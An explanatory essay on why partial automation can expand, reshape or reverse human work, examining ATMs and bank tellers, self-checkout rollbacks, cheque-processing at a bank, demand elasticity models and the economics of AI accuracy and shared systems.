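# Why partial automation sometimes reverses or expands human roles

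## What partial automation is and how human work survives it

Partial automation means that a machine does some of the tasks in a job, or most cases of one task, and people do the rest. It is much more common than the complete replacement of a worker, and its effect on workers is hard to predict from the machine alone. American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s, yet the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, according to the MIT economist David Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*. By 2025 it had fallen to 339,200, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* page. The discount chain Dollar General instead cut back its automation. By mid-2024, it had removed or limited self-checkout, where shoppers scan and pay for goods themselves, in 12,000 of the more than 14,000 stores that had it, the trade publication Grocery Dive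 reported.

### Tasks, jobs and the work left over

A task is one piece of work, such as counting out cash or verifying a signature. A job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one worker to do. Machines nearly always take over tasks rather than whole jobs. The economist James Bessen (2016) defines automation as a machine performing part or all of a task, which reduces or eliminates the human labour the task needs. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, he reviewed the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one that automation seems to have eliminated, the elevator operator.

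An occupation can stay on the census list after losing nearly all its workers, so the count of eliminated occupations is less reassuring than it looks. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) reports that American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Still, complete automation, as happened to elevator operators, is rare, so some human work remains in most cases.

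Residual work is all the human time still needed after automation. It includes tasks nobody automated, checking the machine's output, repair and maintenance, and exceptions, which are cases the machine cannot finish correctly and a person has to deal with. *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a Boston Fed paper by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, describes residual work at Cabot Bank, one of the twenty largest banks in the United States. In 1994 the bank brought in software to read the amounts on cheques. Five years later the software could read about 57 per cent of them. Fast typists keyed in most of the others from an image on a screen, slower typists took the ones the fast typists could not handle, and somebody still had to pull out the staples and turn all the cheques the same way round.

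In a rollback, a company removes a machine it has deployed, restricts it or puts it back under staff control, and people do the work again. Dollar General's move away from self-checkout counts as a rollback even though some stores kept the machines.

### Four outcomes

Arguments about machines and jobs often run together four different results.

Partial automation can increase the number of workers. In the nineteenth century, power looms automated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers grew (Bessen 2015, *Toil and Technology*).

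The same workers can end up doing different tasks. This is roughly what happened to bank tellers until about 2010, as they handled less cash and spent more of the day selling the bank's services.

Partial automation can leave fewer workers with harder tasks. Upstairs at Cabot Bank, a department dealt with the 3 per cent or so of cheques that needed individual attention, for example because the account was closed or overdrawn or the customer had stopped the payment. Each clerk knew one kind of problem, and a cheque might go through three or four people before it reached somebody with the authority to decide. The bank made each clerk responsible for every kind of problem on a set of accounts, which took 80 hours of training, and then replaced the paper with digital images. Staff fell from 650 to 470. Most who remained moved up a pay grade, and managers began to look for recruits with some college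 education.

And the company can withdraw the machine, in which case staff go back to something close to the old job.

### Hours, volume and time per unit

One piece of arithmetic underlies all of these results except the withdrawal:

total human hours = volume of service × human time per unit

Volume is the number of cheques, customers or cases in a given period. Human time per unit is the total time people spend divided by that number, including cases the machine finishes without help, which may need no human time. The equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing without an estimate of how a machine will change volume and time per unit. It is still useful because most confident forecasts of job losses account for changes in time per unit but treat volume as fixed.

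Take an invented claims office that handles 10,000 cases a week at 12 minutes each, and give it a machine.

| | Cases a week | Human minutes per case | Human hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 10,000 | 12 | 2,000 |
| Machine works, demand unchanged | 10,000 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Machine works, demand grows 2.5 times | 25,000 | 6 | 2,500 |
| Machine makes many errors, demand unchanged | 10,000 | 13 | 2,167 |
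| Some errors and some extra demand | 14,000 | 9 | 2,100 |

With demand unchanged, the machine halves the work. If the cheaper or quicker service draws in two and a half times as many cases, hours rise by a quarter although each case takes half as long. In the fourth row demand stays the same, but staff spend an average of 3 minutes a case checking the machine's output and 4 minutes correcting its mistakes, on top of 6 minutes of ordinary work, so the office needs more people than before. The last row shows what is probably the most realistic way for hours to rise, combining a 40 per cent increase in cases with 3 extra minutes a case, neither of which would have raised hours alone.

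If human time per unit falls by a share *s*, volume has to grow by *s*/(1 − *s*) to keep hours level, so halving the time requires doubling the volume. The 98 per cent fall in weavers' time per unit would require a fiftyfold increase in cloth. According to Bessen's later work, Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold over the nineteenth century.

Why would volume grow that much? Bessen answers with a small model. Let *A* be output per hour of labour and *w* the hourly wage. In a competitive market the price of cloth is then *p* = *w*/*A*. If buyers want a quantity *D*(*p*) at that price, the labour needed is

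*L* = *D*(*p*)/*A*

which is the hours identity again, since 1/*A* is human time per unit and *D*(*p*) is volume, now tied to price. What happens to *L* as machines raise *A* depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. Call it ε. A one per cent gain in productivity changes employment by ε − 1 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, hours rise by half a per cent, and with an elasticity of 0.5 they fall by half a per cent. In cotton textiles, output per hour rose nearly thirtyfold over the century and consumption a hundredfold, which implies, if one ignores trade, a little over three times as much labour.

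The same model accounts for the later collapse. When cloth was dear, most people owned less of it than they wanted, and each fall in price released a good deal of new buying. Once they had enough clothes and had moved on to curtains, further cuts in price sold little more, elasticity dropped below one, and every improvement in the looms cost jobs. Bessen finds the same rise and fall in steel and in cars. (Imports explain part of the textile losses, especially from the mid-1990s.)

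The model depends on competition to lower prices. If a firm keeps the saving as profit, its customers have no reason to buy more, and the only remaining effect is that each unit takes less work time. Firms can also increase volume without cutting prices. American banks, for example, spent much of what cash machines saved them on opening more branches.

### When the machine goes

In general, a company removes a machine when the losses it causes, its repairs and the customers it drives away cost more than the wages it saves. The hours identity cannot show whether this will happen.

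Suppose a shop's self-service tills save $60,000 a year in wages. Extra theft and scanning mistakes cost $35,000, repairs cost $12,000, and the shop loses $8,000 in profit from shoppers who go elsewhere. These costs total $55,000, so the tills save the shop $5,000 a year. If theft and mistakes cost $45,000 instead, the shop would lose $5,000 a year by keeping the tills.

The $60,000 in saved wages has to be reduced by the cost of any remaining work, such as an attendant who watches the tills. The calculation should leave out what the shop paid for the tills, because removing them would recover only their resale value, if any. This is one reason a company may rightly keep a machine it would not buy again. Lost customers are the hardest cost to see, because someone who gets annoyed at the till and goes to another shop leaves no record. A company that counts only thefts and repair bills will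 therefore tend to keep its machines too long.

Whether automation is worth keeping can also differ from site to site. Fortune (2025) reported that Dollar General used an AI system to analyse hundreds of thousands of self-checkout purchases and find the stores with the most theft and mis-scanned goods, and that the company planned to keep self-checkout mainly in busy stores with low losses.

Whether a machine stays in use therefore doesn't depend only on whether it reduces human hours. Cash machines stayed while teller numbers held up. A self-service till can cut a shop's staff hours as its maker promised and still be removed because the shop loses more in stock than it saves in wages.

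### Displacement, complementarity and new tasks

Economists sort the effects of a machine on labour under three headings. Displacement is the machine's doing a task that people used to do. Complementarity is the gain in the value of the tasks that remain, because the machine supplies more of whatever those tasks depend on. New tasks are pieces of work that did not exist before. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, put displacement and complementarity into one formula:

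*Q* = (*L*<sub>R</sub> + *C*)<sup>1−β</sup> *L*<sub>N</sub><sup>β</sup>

Here *Q* is output, *L*<sub>R</sub> is labour on routine tasks (those a machine can do by following explicit rules), *L*<sub>N</sub> is labour on non-routine tasks, *C* is computing power, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computing power and routine labour are added together, so one can replace the other, which is called displacement. Non-routine labour multiplies their sum, so an extra hour of non-routine work produces more when there is more computing power. This effect is called complementarity. Using US data from 1960 to 1998, the three economists found labour shifting from routine to non-routine tasks, fastest in the industries that computerised fastest. Much of this shift happened within occupations whose names had not changed.

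The line they drew between routine and non-routine work has since moved. They gave the scrawled handwriting on a personal cheque as an example of something programmed rules could not handle, though Cabot Bank's software was already reading much of it. The formula still holds, since a task can move from *L*<sub>N</sub> to *L*<sub>R</sub>, but a list of safe tasks from 2003 is not a reliable guide to the present.

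In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe a "reinstatement effect", in which technology creates tasks that people do better than machines and so offsets some of labour's losses to automation. They attribute the slow growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, particularly in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They infer this from industry-level data, since no one keeps a record of tasks as they appear and vanish. Job titles are a poor substitute for such a record. After 1994 Cabot Bank had "image balancers", a new title there, but they found and corrected errors in deposits, as the proof machine operators had done on paper.

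### Why a headcount is not enough

You can't tell from employment alone which of these mechanisms was at work. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American occupations that lost routine tasks to computers, and in both, employment and pay moved in opposite directions. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

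Autor and Thompson attribute the pattern to which tasks computers left to people. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, so fewer people could do the job and those who could earned more. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that took training and kept counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anybody can do, so more people entered the job. Neil Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers: satellite navigation made knowledge of the streets worthless, wages fell and the number of drivers rose. The number of weavers also grew in the nineteenth century, but their wages rose sharply relative to those of other workers, which suggests growing demand for cloth and for their skill at running several looms. Employment can therefore rise because customers want more of the service or because the work has become easy enough for more people to do, and wages help distinguish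 the two.

Autor and Thompson concede that the number of accounting clerks might have fallen because businesses already had all the bookkeeping they wanted, and rising pay would not rule that out. An occupation's headcount also misses work that has moved to a related occupation. Automated telephone systems led to fewer switchboard operators but more receptionists, who took over the conversations with callers.

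Even in a single department whose managers can explain what happened, it is hard to isolate how many job losses were due to automation. Cabot Bank's exceptions staff fell by 180, but 120 of those positions went before the imaging system was running, when the bank divided the work by account. According to the Boston Fed article, however, the managers may have found this reorganisation worthwhile only because they knew the imaging system was coming.

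## Cash machines, bank tellers and mobile banking

The effect of cash machines on bank tellers is harder to explain than the changes in one department at Cabot Bank, because it involves a whole country over half a century. During that time, American banks also merged, opened counters in supermarkets and gained the right to open branches where state law had barred them.

### The spread of the machines

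A branch of Chemical Bank on Long Island installed the first American cash machine in 1969, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. Early models sometimes swallowed cards or paid out the wrong sum, and few banks bought them. Then in 1977 Citibank, the second-largest American bank by deposits, put machines in its branches, which the *New York Times* called a $50 million gamble. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, puts the cost of a transaction at 27 cents by machine and $1.07 by teller. Customers were wary at first, but the machine took about 30 seconds to do what took a teller several minutes, and it worked at night.

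Saving 80 cents on each $1.07 transaction would have cut costs by three-quarters if customers had made the same number of transactions, but they made more because cash was easier to get. A customer who replaced one trip to the teller with four trips to the machine would have cost the bank $1.08 instead of $1.07. Estimates of the cost of a teller transaction also vary. *Quantifying the Business Value of Information Technology* (Banker and Kauffman, 1989) uses 90 cents for a large Pennsylvania bank in 1986, and The Financial Brand, a trade publication, gives 48 cents for 1992, apparently counting only the teller's pay.

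Citibank also gained customers, and its share of New York City's retail deposits rose from 4 per cent in 1977 to 13.4 per cent in 1988, Banker and Kauffman report. The machines were only one part of its campaign for ordinary depositors, but rivals had good reason to copy them. The law also did not treat a machine as a branch, so a bank could install one where it could not open an office. American banks had 13,800 machines in 1979 and 109,080 in 1994, according to a National Academies table. The number quadrupled to about 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2016).

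### Bessen's explanation and its numbers

Bessen argues that teller jobs survived because cash machines made branches cheaper to run, and banks competing for customers opened more branches. Between 1988 and 2004, he writes, the number of tellers needed at an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent.

If the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 while the number of branches rose by 43 per cent, urban branches would have employed 7 per cent fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988 (13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93). The number of branches would have had to rise by 54 per cent to keep the number of tellers the same (20/13 = 1.54). For every 100 branches in 1988, smaller staffs would have eliminated 700 teller jobs, and the 43 extra branches would have restored 559 of them. The new branches would therefore have made up for most of the loss, but people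 usually draw a stronger conclusion from the story.

A worse problem is that Bessen's figures of 20 and 13 tellers per branch may count all staff. In *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches*, Hannan and Hanweck (2008) estimated from census data that the average urban branch of a commercial bank had about 20 employees of all kinds in 1988, 16 in 1994 and a little over 13 in 2004. Bessen's article gives no source for his figures, but the years and values match so closely that he, or somebody he relied on, probably mistook a count of all staff for a count of tellers. Autor and Oks both repeat the figures as counts of tellers.

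A rough check also suggests that thirteen tellers per branch is too many. *Potential Employment Effects of the Restructuring of Retail Banking*, by the New York Fed economist Radecki (1997), put the number of commercial bank branches at about 50,000 and the entire staff of a conventional branch at the equivalent of twelve full-time employees. Thirteen tellers in each branch would make 650,000, but Autor's national totals, which include tellers at credit unions and savings banks, are 500,000 for 1980 and 550,000 for 2010. So the figures are decent evidence that staff per branch fell by about a third, but they don't show how much of the drop was in tellers.

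The 43 per cent figure may also overstate how many new branches opened. Hannan and Hanweck found that commercial banks had 39 per cent more branches nationwide in 2006 than in 1988, but the increase was only 12 per cent when they included the branches of savings associations, lenders that took deposits mainly to finance home loans. Many savings associations closed or were sold to banks during the period. When a bank takes over a savings branch, it counts as a new bank branch, even though no additional branch has opened and the staff may be the same.

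Takeovers may explain some of the fall in staff per branch. In 1988, savings branches in cities had about 13 employees, compared with 20 at bank branches. If every additional bank branch had been a former savings branch of that size, the average would have dropped to about 18 even if no branch had cut staff. This upper limit still leaves most of the fall unexplained, so branches did come to operate with fewer people.

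### What the machines did to teller labour

Banker and Kauffman came closest in this literature to measuring the first step in Bessen's argument, that cash machines let a branch run with fewer tellers. Using three months of 1986 records for 87 branches and 78 machines at the Pennsylvania bank they studied, they compared teller hours per transaction at branches with and without a machine, adjusting for how many of the transactions were deposits.

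Tellers spent longer on each deposit where there was a machine, about 3.2 minutes against 2.3 when their estimates are converted into minutes. The two researchers found no reliable difference for other transactions. They interpreted this to mean that customers took simple deposits to the machine and left the complicated ones to the tellers. The evidence is thin, since the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The bank also tended to install machines where tellers were already busiest, and because it had recently reorganised after a merger, the researchers could not compare the same branch before and after it got a machine.

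They then estimated how many transactions one machine at a suburban branch took away from tellers. It handled 18,507 transactions in the quarter. Using a model of all 78 machines that allowed for local income, passing traffic and other factors, they calculated that the same machine would have handled 13,820 away from a branch. They attributed the other 4,687 to customers who would otherwise have queued for a teller. At 90 cents per transaction, that came to $4,218 of teller work.

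That is not much labour. Even if each of the 4,687 transactions had taken as long as a deposit, the saving would be about 250 hours, less than half of what one full-time teller works in a quarter. The method may understate the effect, because it assumes that none of the 13,820 other transactions saved a teller any work, and a person who withdraws cash at a supermarket machine on Saturday may well skip the bank on Monday. Machines in 1986 also did less than later ones. Still, cutting a branch from 20 employees to 13 would take several such machines and other changes.

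The same machine was worth far more to the bank for the extra savings deposits it attracted. Banker and Kauffman valued these at $28,430 a quarter, out of a total benefit of about $37,500, of which replaced labour made up 11 per cent. They warned that few of the bank's machines brought such gains. Most were in areas where rival banks also had machines, and probably attracted no extra deposits.

### How elastic demand would have to be

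The second step in the argument is that banks opened more branches because branches became cheaper. In another account of the case, Bessen writes that banks' demand for branches "was elastic" but gives no figure, though one can work out what it would have to be for the argument to hold.

In his model of cotton cloth, labour is the only cost, so the price falls as fast as the labour does. A branch also pays for rent, managers, loan officers and computers. Let *k* be the tellers' share of the cost of running a branch and *s* the share of teller time that the machines save. The cost of a branch then falls by *ks*. If the number of branches responds to cost with a constant elasticity ε, teller labour changes by the factor

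(1 − *s*) × (1 − *ks*)<sup>−ε</sup>

and it stays level when

ε = ln(1 − *s*) / ln(1 − *ks*)

If we assume for now that Bessen's figures describe tellers, *s* is 35 per cent. If tellers make up 30 per cent of the cost of a branch, a share invented for this example, that cost falls by 10.5 per cent, and the elasticity needed to save every teller's job is ln 0.65 / ln 0.895, or about 3.9.

| Tellers' share of branch cost | Fall in branch cost | Elasticity needed to keep teller labour level |
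|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% | 5.9 |
| 30% | 10.5% | 3.9 |
| 50% | 17.5% | 2.2 |
| 100% | 35.0% | 1.0 |

When the automated tasks make up a smaller share of costs, saving money on them can raise demand less. Cash machines also cost money to buy, fill and repair, so the net saving is smaller and demand must be more elastic to make up for the teller work they replace.

If tellers accounted for 30 per cent of costs and lower costs were banks' only reason to open branches, the recorded 43 per cent rise in urban bank branches implies an elasticity of about 3.2. The 12 per cent rise in bank and savings branches together implies about 1. The same calculation gives about 1.4 for the growth of cotton weaving in the nineteenth century, the textbook case of a product people wanted much more of. Banks' demand for branches is unlikely to have been more than twice as sensitive to cost as that, so they probably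 had other reasons to open them.

### Other reasons for more branches

Deregulation is one possible explanation for the new branches. Many states had restricted how many branches a bank could open and where, and they relaxed these rules in the 1980s and 1990s. In the passage Oks quotes, Autor partly credits deregulation, in a parenthesis that others tend to omit when they retell the story.

Hannan and Hanweck followed 318 urban and about 1,900 rural banking markets from 1988 to 2004. After a state lifted its branching restrictions, the number of branches rose above the national trend by about 10 per cent in urban markets and 5 per cent in rural ones. Illinois, where the restrictions had been especially strict, had 66 per cent more banking offices in 2006 than in 1994, while the number of commercial bank offices in the country as a whole grew by 27 per cent. The 10 per cent effect is much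 smaller than the 43 per cent increase, so this deregulation was a partial cause. However, their measure covers only branching within a state, and any nationwide effect of banks expanding across state lines would be counted as part of the national trend.

Growth in people and incomes mattered more. Urban markets with 10 per cent more people had 7 per cent more branches, and those with 10 per cent higher income per head had 6 per cent more. Between 1988 and 2005 the American population grew by 21 per cent and total real disposable income by nearly 66 per cent. By those estimates, this growth alone would have produced about 38 per cent more branches, without any effect from cash machines or deregulation. The actual increase, including savings branches, was 12 per cent. This calculation is crude because it applies differences between markets to growth over time, but the shortfall is awkward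 for Bessen's argument. If cheaper branches raised the number, something else must have lowered it by more.

Suburban growth is also among the explanations for the increase in branches, though nobody has isolated its effect. Hannan and Hanweck reason that additional residents tend to settle where existing branches serve them poorly, which fits new suburbs. In the 87 urban areas for which they had traffic data, the number of branches also grew faster where congestion grew faster, presumably because people would no longer drive as far to a bank. However, after they controlled for total population, markets that drew more newcomers did not gain extra branches.

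One of Hannan and Hanweck's results supports Bessen's argument. Staff per branch fell unusually fast in markets where the number of branches grew unusually fast. They suggest that banks may have opened more branches because each needed fewer people, but they do not claim this was the cause, since the new branches may simply have been smaller. Radecki describes one kind of smaller branch, the supermarket counter, which needed six full-time-equivalent staff instead of twelve and cost half as much to run. A bank that replaced one ordinary branch with two of these would have had twice as many branches, half the staff in each and the same total staff, even if cash machines played no part.

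Bessen (2015), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, adjusted for part-time work, which can keep up the headcount while hours fall. He added up all the hours tellers worked and divided by 2,080, the hours in a full-time year, so two half-time tellers count as one. By this measure, teller employment grew by 2.0 per cent a year from 2000 to 2013, faster than the American workforce as a whole.

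If tellers also sold loans and credit cards, banks had a reason to keep them besides handling cash. The evidence that selling changed the job everywhere is mixed. *It's Not Just the ATMs*, a study of two American banks, found that new technology affected tellers differently at each, depending on the strategy managers chose. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still describes the job mainly as processing routine transactions, and says tellers "may recommend" products and pass interested customers on to somebody else. The entry requirements and pay also do not fit a job that has turned into skilled sales work. Tellers typically need a high school diploma and a short period of training, and their median pay in 2025 was $43,030, against $50,980 for all occupations.

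Bessen's account therefore holds only in part. Branches shrank, banks opened more of them, and cheaper staffing probably helped. But the figures are not enough to show that the machines created as much teller work as they took away. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy notes that tellers made up a smaller share of American employment in 2010 than in 1980. Their numbers had also risen much faster before the machines were common. The University of Michigan's Ford School puts them at just under 300,000 in 1970, and Autor's figure for 1980 is 500,000, so they grew by about two-thirds in ten years and then by a tenth in the next thirty. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but a difference in definition could not alone explain so large a slowdown.

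According to Bessen's working paper, total bank employment surged until the early 1980s, partly because of deregulation, then fell through the savings and loan crisis and the 1990s before recovering. During the decline, the Cleveland Fed published a commentary titled *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (1997). Someone judging in 1997 whether cash machines had reduced teller jobs would have reached the opposite conclusion from someone judging in 2010.

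### The fall after 2010

Teller jobs began to disappear just as their survival became famous. Oks reports that the number of full-time tellers fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022, a drop of about half in twelve years. The number recovered slightly at the end of the 2010s, then collapsed during the pandemic. He rules out the financial crisis as the cause because banks employed about as many tellers in 2010 as in 2007 and kept cutting after they had recovered.

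The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 339,200 teller jobs in 2025, more than twice Oks's figure for 2022. The figures differ because they measure different things, not because the number of tellers doubled. Most disagreements about the teller case come from mixing the two counts.

| Source | What it counts | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan's Ford School | Teller jobs | Just under 300,000 in 1970, about 600,000 in 2010 |
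| Autor | Tellers | 500,000 in 1980, about 550,000 in 2010 |
| Bessen | Hours worked, as full-time equivalents | Up 2.0% a year from 2000 to 2013 |
| Oks | Full-time tellers only | 332,000 in 2010, 164,000 in 2022 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | All teller jobs, full-time and part-time | 339,200 in 2025, 294,500 projected for 2035 |

The two series differ mainly because Oks's leaves out part-time tellers and the official one includes them, but that may not explain the whole gap. The Bureau states that most tellers work full time, which would mean at least 170,000 full-time tellers in 2025, already slightly above Oks's figure for 2022. Surveys may also define tellers differently, especially after banks gave them other work. Even a single series can mix sources, as in the chart that the IMF (2015) printed with Bessen's article, which combines census samples with Bureau figures.

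Recent figures all show a decline in teller jobs. The Bureau's total for 2025 is 38 per cent below Autor's for 2010, and the Bureau projects a further 13 per cent fall by 2035. It still expects about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace tellers who retire or move to other work.

The starting year matters as much as the choice of series. Vice-President J. D. Vance told an interviewer that the United States has more tellers today than when the cash machine was created, and Oks calls this false. The claim is plainly false if the comparison starts in 1980, but it is just about true if it starts from the Ford School's figure for 1970, a year after Chemical Bank's first machine, for reasons that have little to do with cash machines.

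### Automating a task or removing the need for it

Oks attributes the reversal to the smartphone. Cash machines did part of a teller's work, but customers still went to a bank. Banking apps let them pay, check a balance or deposit a cheque without going anywhere, so branches lost their purpose. The number of commercial bank branches per head peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30 per cent. Bank of America closed about 40 per cent of its branches between 2008 and 2025, and cut its total staff from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018.

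He therefore distinguishes between automating a task and making it unnecessary. A machine that automates a task leaves the worker's other tasks in place. When customers stop coming to the branch, tellers lose those other tasks too, including ones that had gained value after the machine arrived, such as selling credit cards.

Mobile banking can cut teller jobs abruptly because it lets banks close whole branches. Suppose a town has four branches with five tellers each, and cash machines allow each branch to manage with three. If a branch needs at least three tellers to stay open all day, better cash machines would not reduce that number further. But if phones then halve the number of visits, the bank can close two branches, which eliminates six teller jobs at once, along with any advising and selling those tellers did.

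One of Oks's readers objected by asking why the internet had not already made branches unnecessary, citing a 2005 Pew survey in which 44 per cent reported using online banking, three years before the first banking apps. In 2007, Hannan and Hanweck were puzzled that cash machines and online banking had not reduced the number of branches. If remote banking makes branches unnecessary, they should have started closing around 2000, but banks kept opening them for most of the decade.

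The best reply is that a home computer could not easily take in a paper cheque. It could show a balance and pay a bill, but customers who received cheques still had to visit a branch or a machine. A phone has a camera that can photograph the cheque, though Brookings also credits the Check 21 Act, which Congress passed in 2003, with helping to make deposits by phone possible. Bank of America's chief executive likewise noted that online banking had existed since the 1990s but called the iPhone a "game changer".

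That reply weakens the distinction, though, because photographing a cheque automates a teller's task. Branch visits became unnecessary because machines took over the reasons for them one by one, and the last few happened to move to the phone together. The difference between automating tasks and removing the need for them may be one of degree, with people no longer making the trip once too few reasons for it remain.

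Oks also has no test that separates the effect of phones from the effects of other changes in the same years. Hannan and Hanweck found that when the rate banks earned on their assets fell by 10 per cent, urban markets had about 3 per cent fewer branches, because deposits were worth less to collect. Interest rates stayed near zero for years after 2008, which would have encouraged closures even without apps, and the pandemic also closed branches. The Bureau of Labor Statistics agrees with Oks about online banking and mobile cheque deposits, but it expects tellers per branch to fall as well, because newer cash machines can issue debit cards and detect counterfeit notes, and video links allow one teller to serve several branches. Cash machines are therefore still reducing tellers' work, and banks are no longer opening branches to make up for it.

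Oks applies his distinction to AI, expecting little displacement while companies fit it into jobs designed for people and a great deal once they organise work around the machines. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, likewise places AI and jobs "still in an ATM phase". Either remark is hard to use as a forecast because the timing is uncertain. Radecki wrote in 1997 that telephone centres and supermarket counters would allow banks to close branches, and Wells Fargo was then planning to replace about 1,000 conventional branches in California with 500, half of them in supermarkets. He was broadly right about what would happen to branches, but American banks as a whole kept adding them for about another decade.

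## Why automation stops part-way and what happens to the tasks left over

Cash machines left tellers the complicated deposits and disputes because no machine of the time could handle them. With AI, a company may instead stop short of full automation because a system that gets a task right nearly every time can cost many times more than one that gets it right most of the time.

### The cost of accuracy

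*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) builds on a well-known pattern in machine learning. More training data, a larger model or more computing reduces an AI system's mistakes, but each addition helps less than the one before. A firm should stop paying for improvements when the next one would cost more than the labour it would save, and leave the remaining work to a person.

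To put numbers on this, they had to work out how much labour a given level of accuracy saves. They assume that the time a person takes over a decision is proportional to the uncertainty the person has to resolve, a relation that psychologists have found in reaction times since the 1950s. Let *H*<sub>task</sub> be the uncertainty before anybody has looked at the case, *H*<sub>AI</sub> what remains after the machine has given its answer, and *H*<sub>req</sub> what remains after an ordinary worker has finished, since workers make mistakes too. The machine then saves this share of the worker's time:

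*r* = (*H*<sub>task</sub> − *H*<sub>AI</sub>) / (*H*<sub>task</sub> − *H*<sub>req</sub>)

The share of the worker's time that a machine saves reaches its maximum of 1 when the machine is as accurate as the worker. Suppose an inspector decides whether a part is sound or faulty, and the two are equally likely. The uncertainty starts at ln 2, or 0.69. If the inspector normally reduces it to 0.10 and a machine reduces it to 0.25, the machine saves 0.44/0.59, or about three-quarters, of the inspector's time.

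The firm chooses the accuracy that minimizes the combined cost of wages and the machine. The figures below are invented and describe an inspection task that costs each firm $200,000 a year in wages.

| Share of the work the machine saves | Yearly cost of the machine | Total cost, one firm | Total cost, ten firms sharing one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 60% | $40,000 | $120,000 | $840,000 |
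| 80% | $60,000 | $100,000 | $460,000 |
| 90% | $100,000 | $120,000 | $300,000 |
| 100% | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

A firm on its own does best with a machine that saves 80 per cent of the work and an inspector for the rest. Going on to 100 per cent would add $190,000 to the cost of the machine and save only $40,000 in wages. Ten firms that share a machine do best with full automation, because they split the cost of developing it. (The table leaves out running costs, which grow with use.)

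To estimate the real cost curve, Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model in 80 set-ups, varying the number of images, the size of the model and the number of categories. They calculate that a small set-up would save 80 per cent of the labour when there are two categories. Using four times the images, five times the training steps and a model twenty times the size would raise that only to 91 per cent. With 500 categories, the same expansion would raise the saving from 35 to 75 per cent.

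Li and colleagues applied the curve to 420 tasks that American workers do at least partly by eye, such as inspecting baggage. In late 2023 they surveyed 3,778 people about how often workers make mistakes at these tasks, and how often someone guessing blindfolded would. Each task got about ten answers. The paper calls the respondents "domain experts", but they were recruited through an online survey platform and needed only two years' work experience and familiarity with the occupation. Li and colleagues used the AI model GPT-4o to estimate how many separate judgements each task involves, and five researchers checked the estimates.

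### One system for each firm or one for everybody

If every firm had to build its own system, automation would pay for itself on 10.8 per cent of the wages spent on this visual work. Partially automating tasks accounts for 8.4 points of that, and fully automating them for 2.4. More than 99.99 per cent of firms would automate nothing, because only a few very large employers do enough of any one task to cover the cost of automating it.

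Automation would be worthwhile for far more work if firms shared systems. If all the firms in an industry group used the same system for a task, automation would be worthwhile for tasks that account for 96.7 per cent of the pay. With one system per task for the whole economy, the figure would be 99.6 per cent, and full automation would be the best choice for 95.8 per cent of the pay.

Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run. Their figures support that mainly for firms that build their own systems. They treat the case where firms across the economy share a system as an upper limit, and it does require a task to be much the same from one firm to the next. But companies already buy language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at a price per use, so the shared case is probably the better guide for AI agents. It points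 towards fuller automation of any task the agents can do at all.

Even "full" automation here covers only the visual part of a job. A driver checking a van also listens to the engine and feels the tyres. If everybody shared one system, the visual work worth automating would still come to less than 4 per cent of all American pay. With systems shared within industry groups, machines would take over about 24 per cent of the working time of an airport security screener and about 6 per cent of that of a zoologist, who may have to tell more than 250 kinds of animal apart. Li and colleagues hold output, wages and the list of tasks fixed, so their results do not show what the remaining work would be worth after automation.

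### What the tenth step is worth

It may be worth more than before if it contains a bottleneck task, one that limits the output of the whole process however fast the other tasks become. The economist Michael Kremer gave this idea its usual form in 1993. He called it the O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and Autor used it to explain why machines often raise the value of the work they leave to people. Output in the model is the product of the quality of every step:

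*Y* = *q*<sub>1</sub> × *q*<sub>2</sub> × … × *q*<sub>n</sub>

Suppose an order is worth $1,000 if ten steps all go right and nothing otherwise, and that each step goes right nine times in ten. All ten go right 35 per cent of the time, so the average order is worth $349. Training the person at the tenth step to get it right 99 times in 100 would add $35. If machines do the other nine steps and get each of them right 99 times in 100, the average order is worth $822, and the same training would add $82. Automating the other steps therefore more than doubles the value of training the person, even though the person's own work has not changed.

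The calculation is the same whether a worker or a machine does the tenth step, so a machine that did it well would also be worth more than twice as much as before. The firm therefore has a stronger reason both to train the worker and to replace them. The argument favours workers only while machines cannot do some essential step, or cannot do it cheaply.

Autor states this condition explicitly in his lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As long as output depends on some task that only people do, the value of their work grows with output. Once machines can do every such task, a worker adds only the value of the computing power that would otherwise have done the work. Restrepo (2025) finds that, in the limit, wages settle at the cost of that computing power and labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

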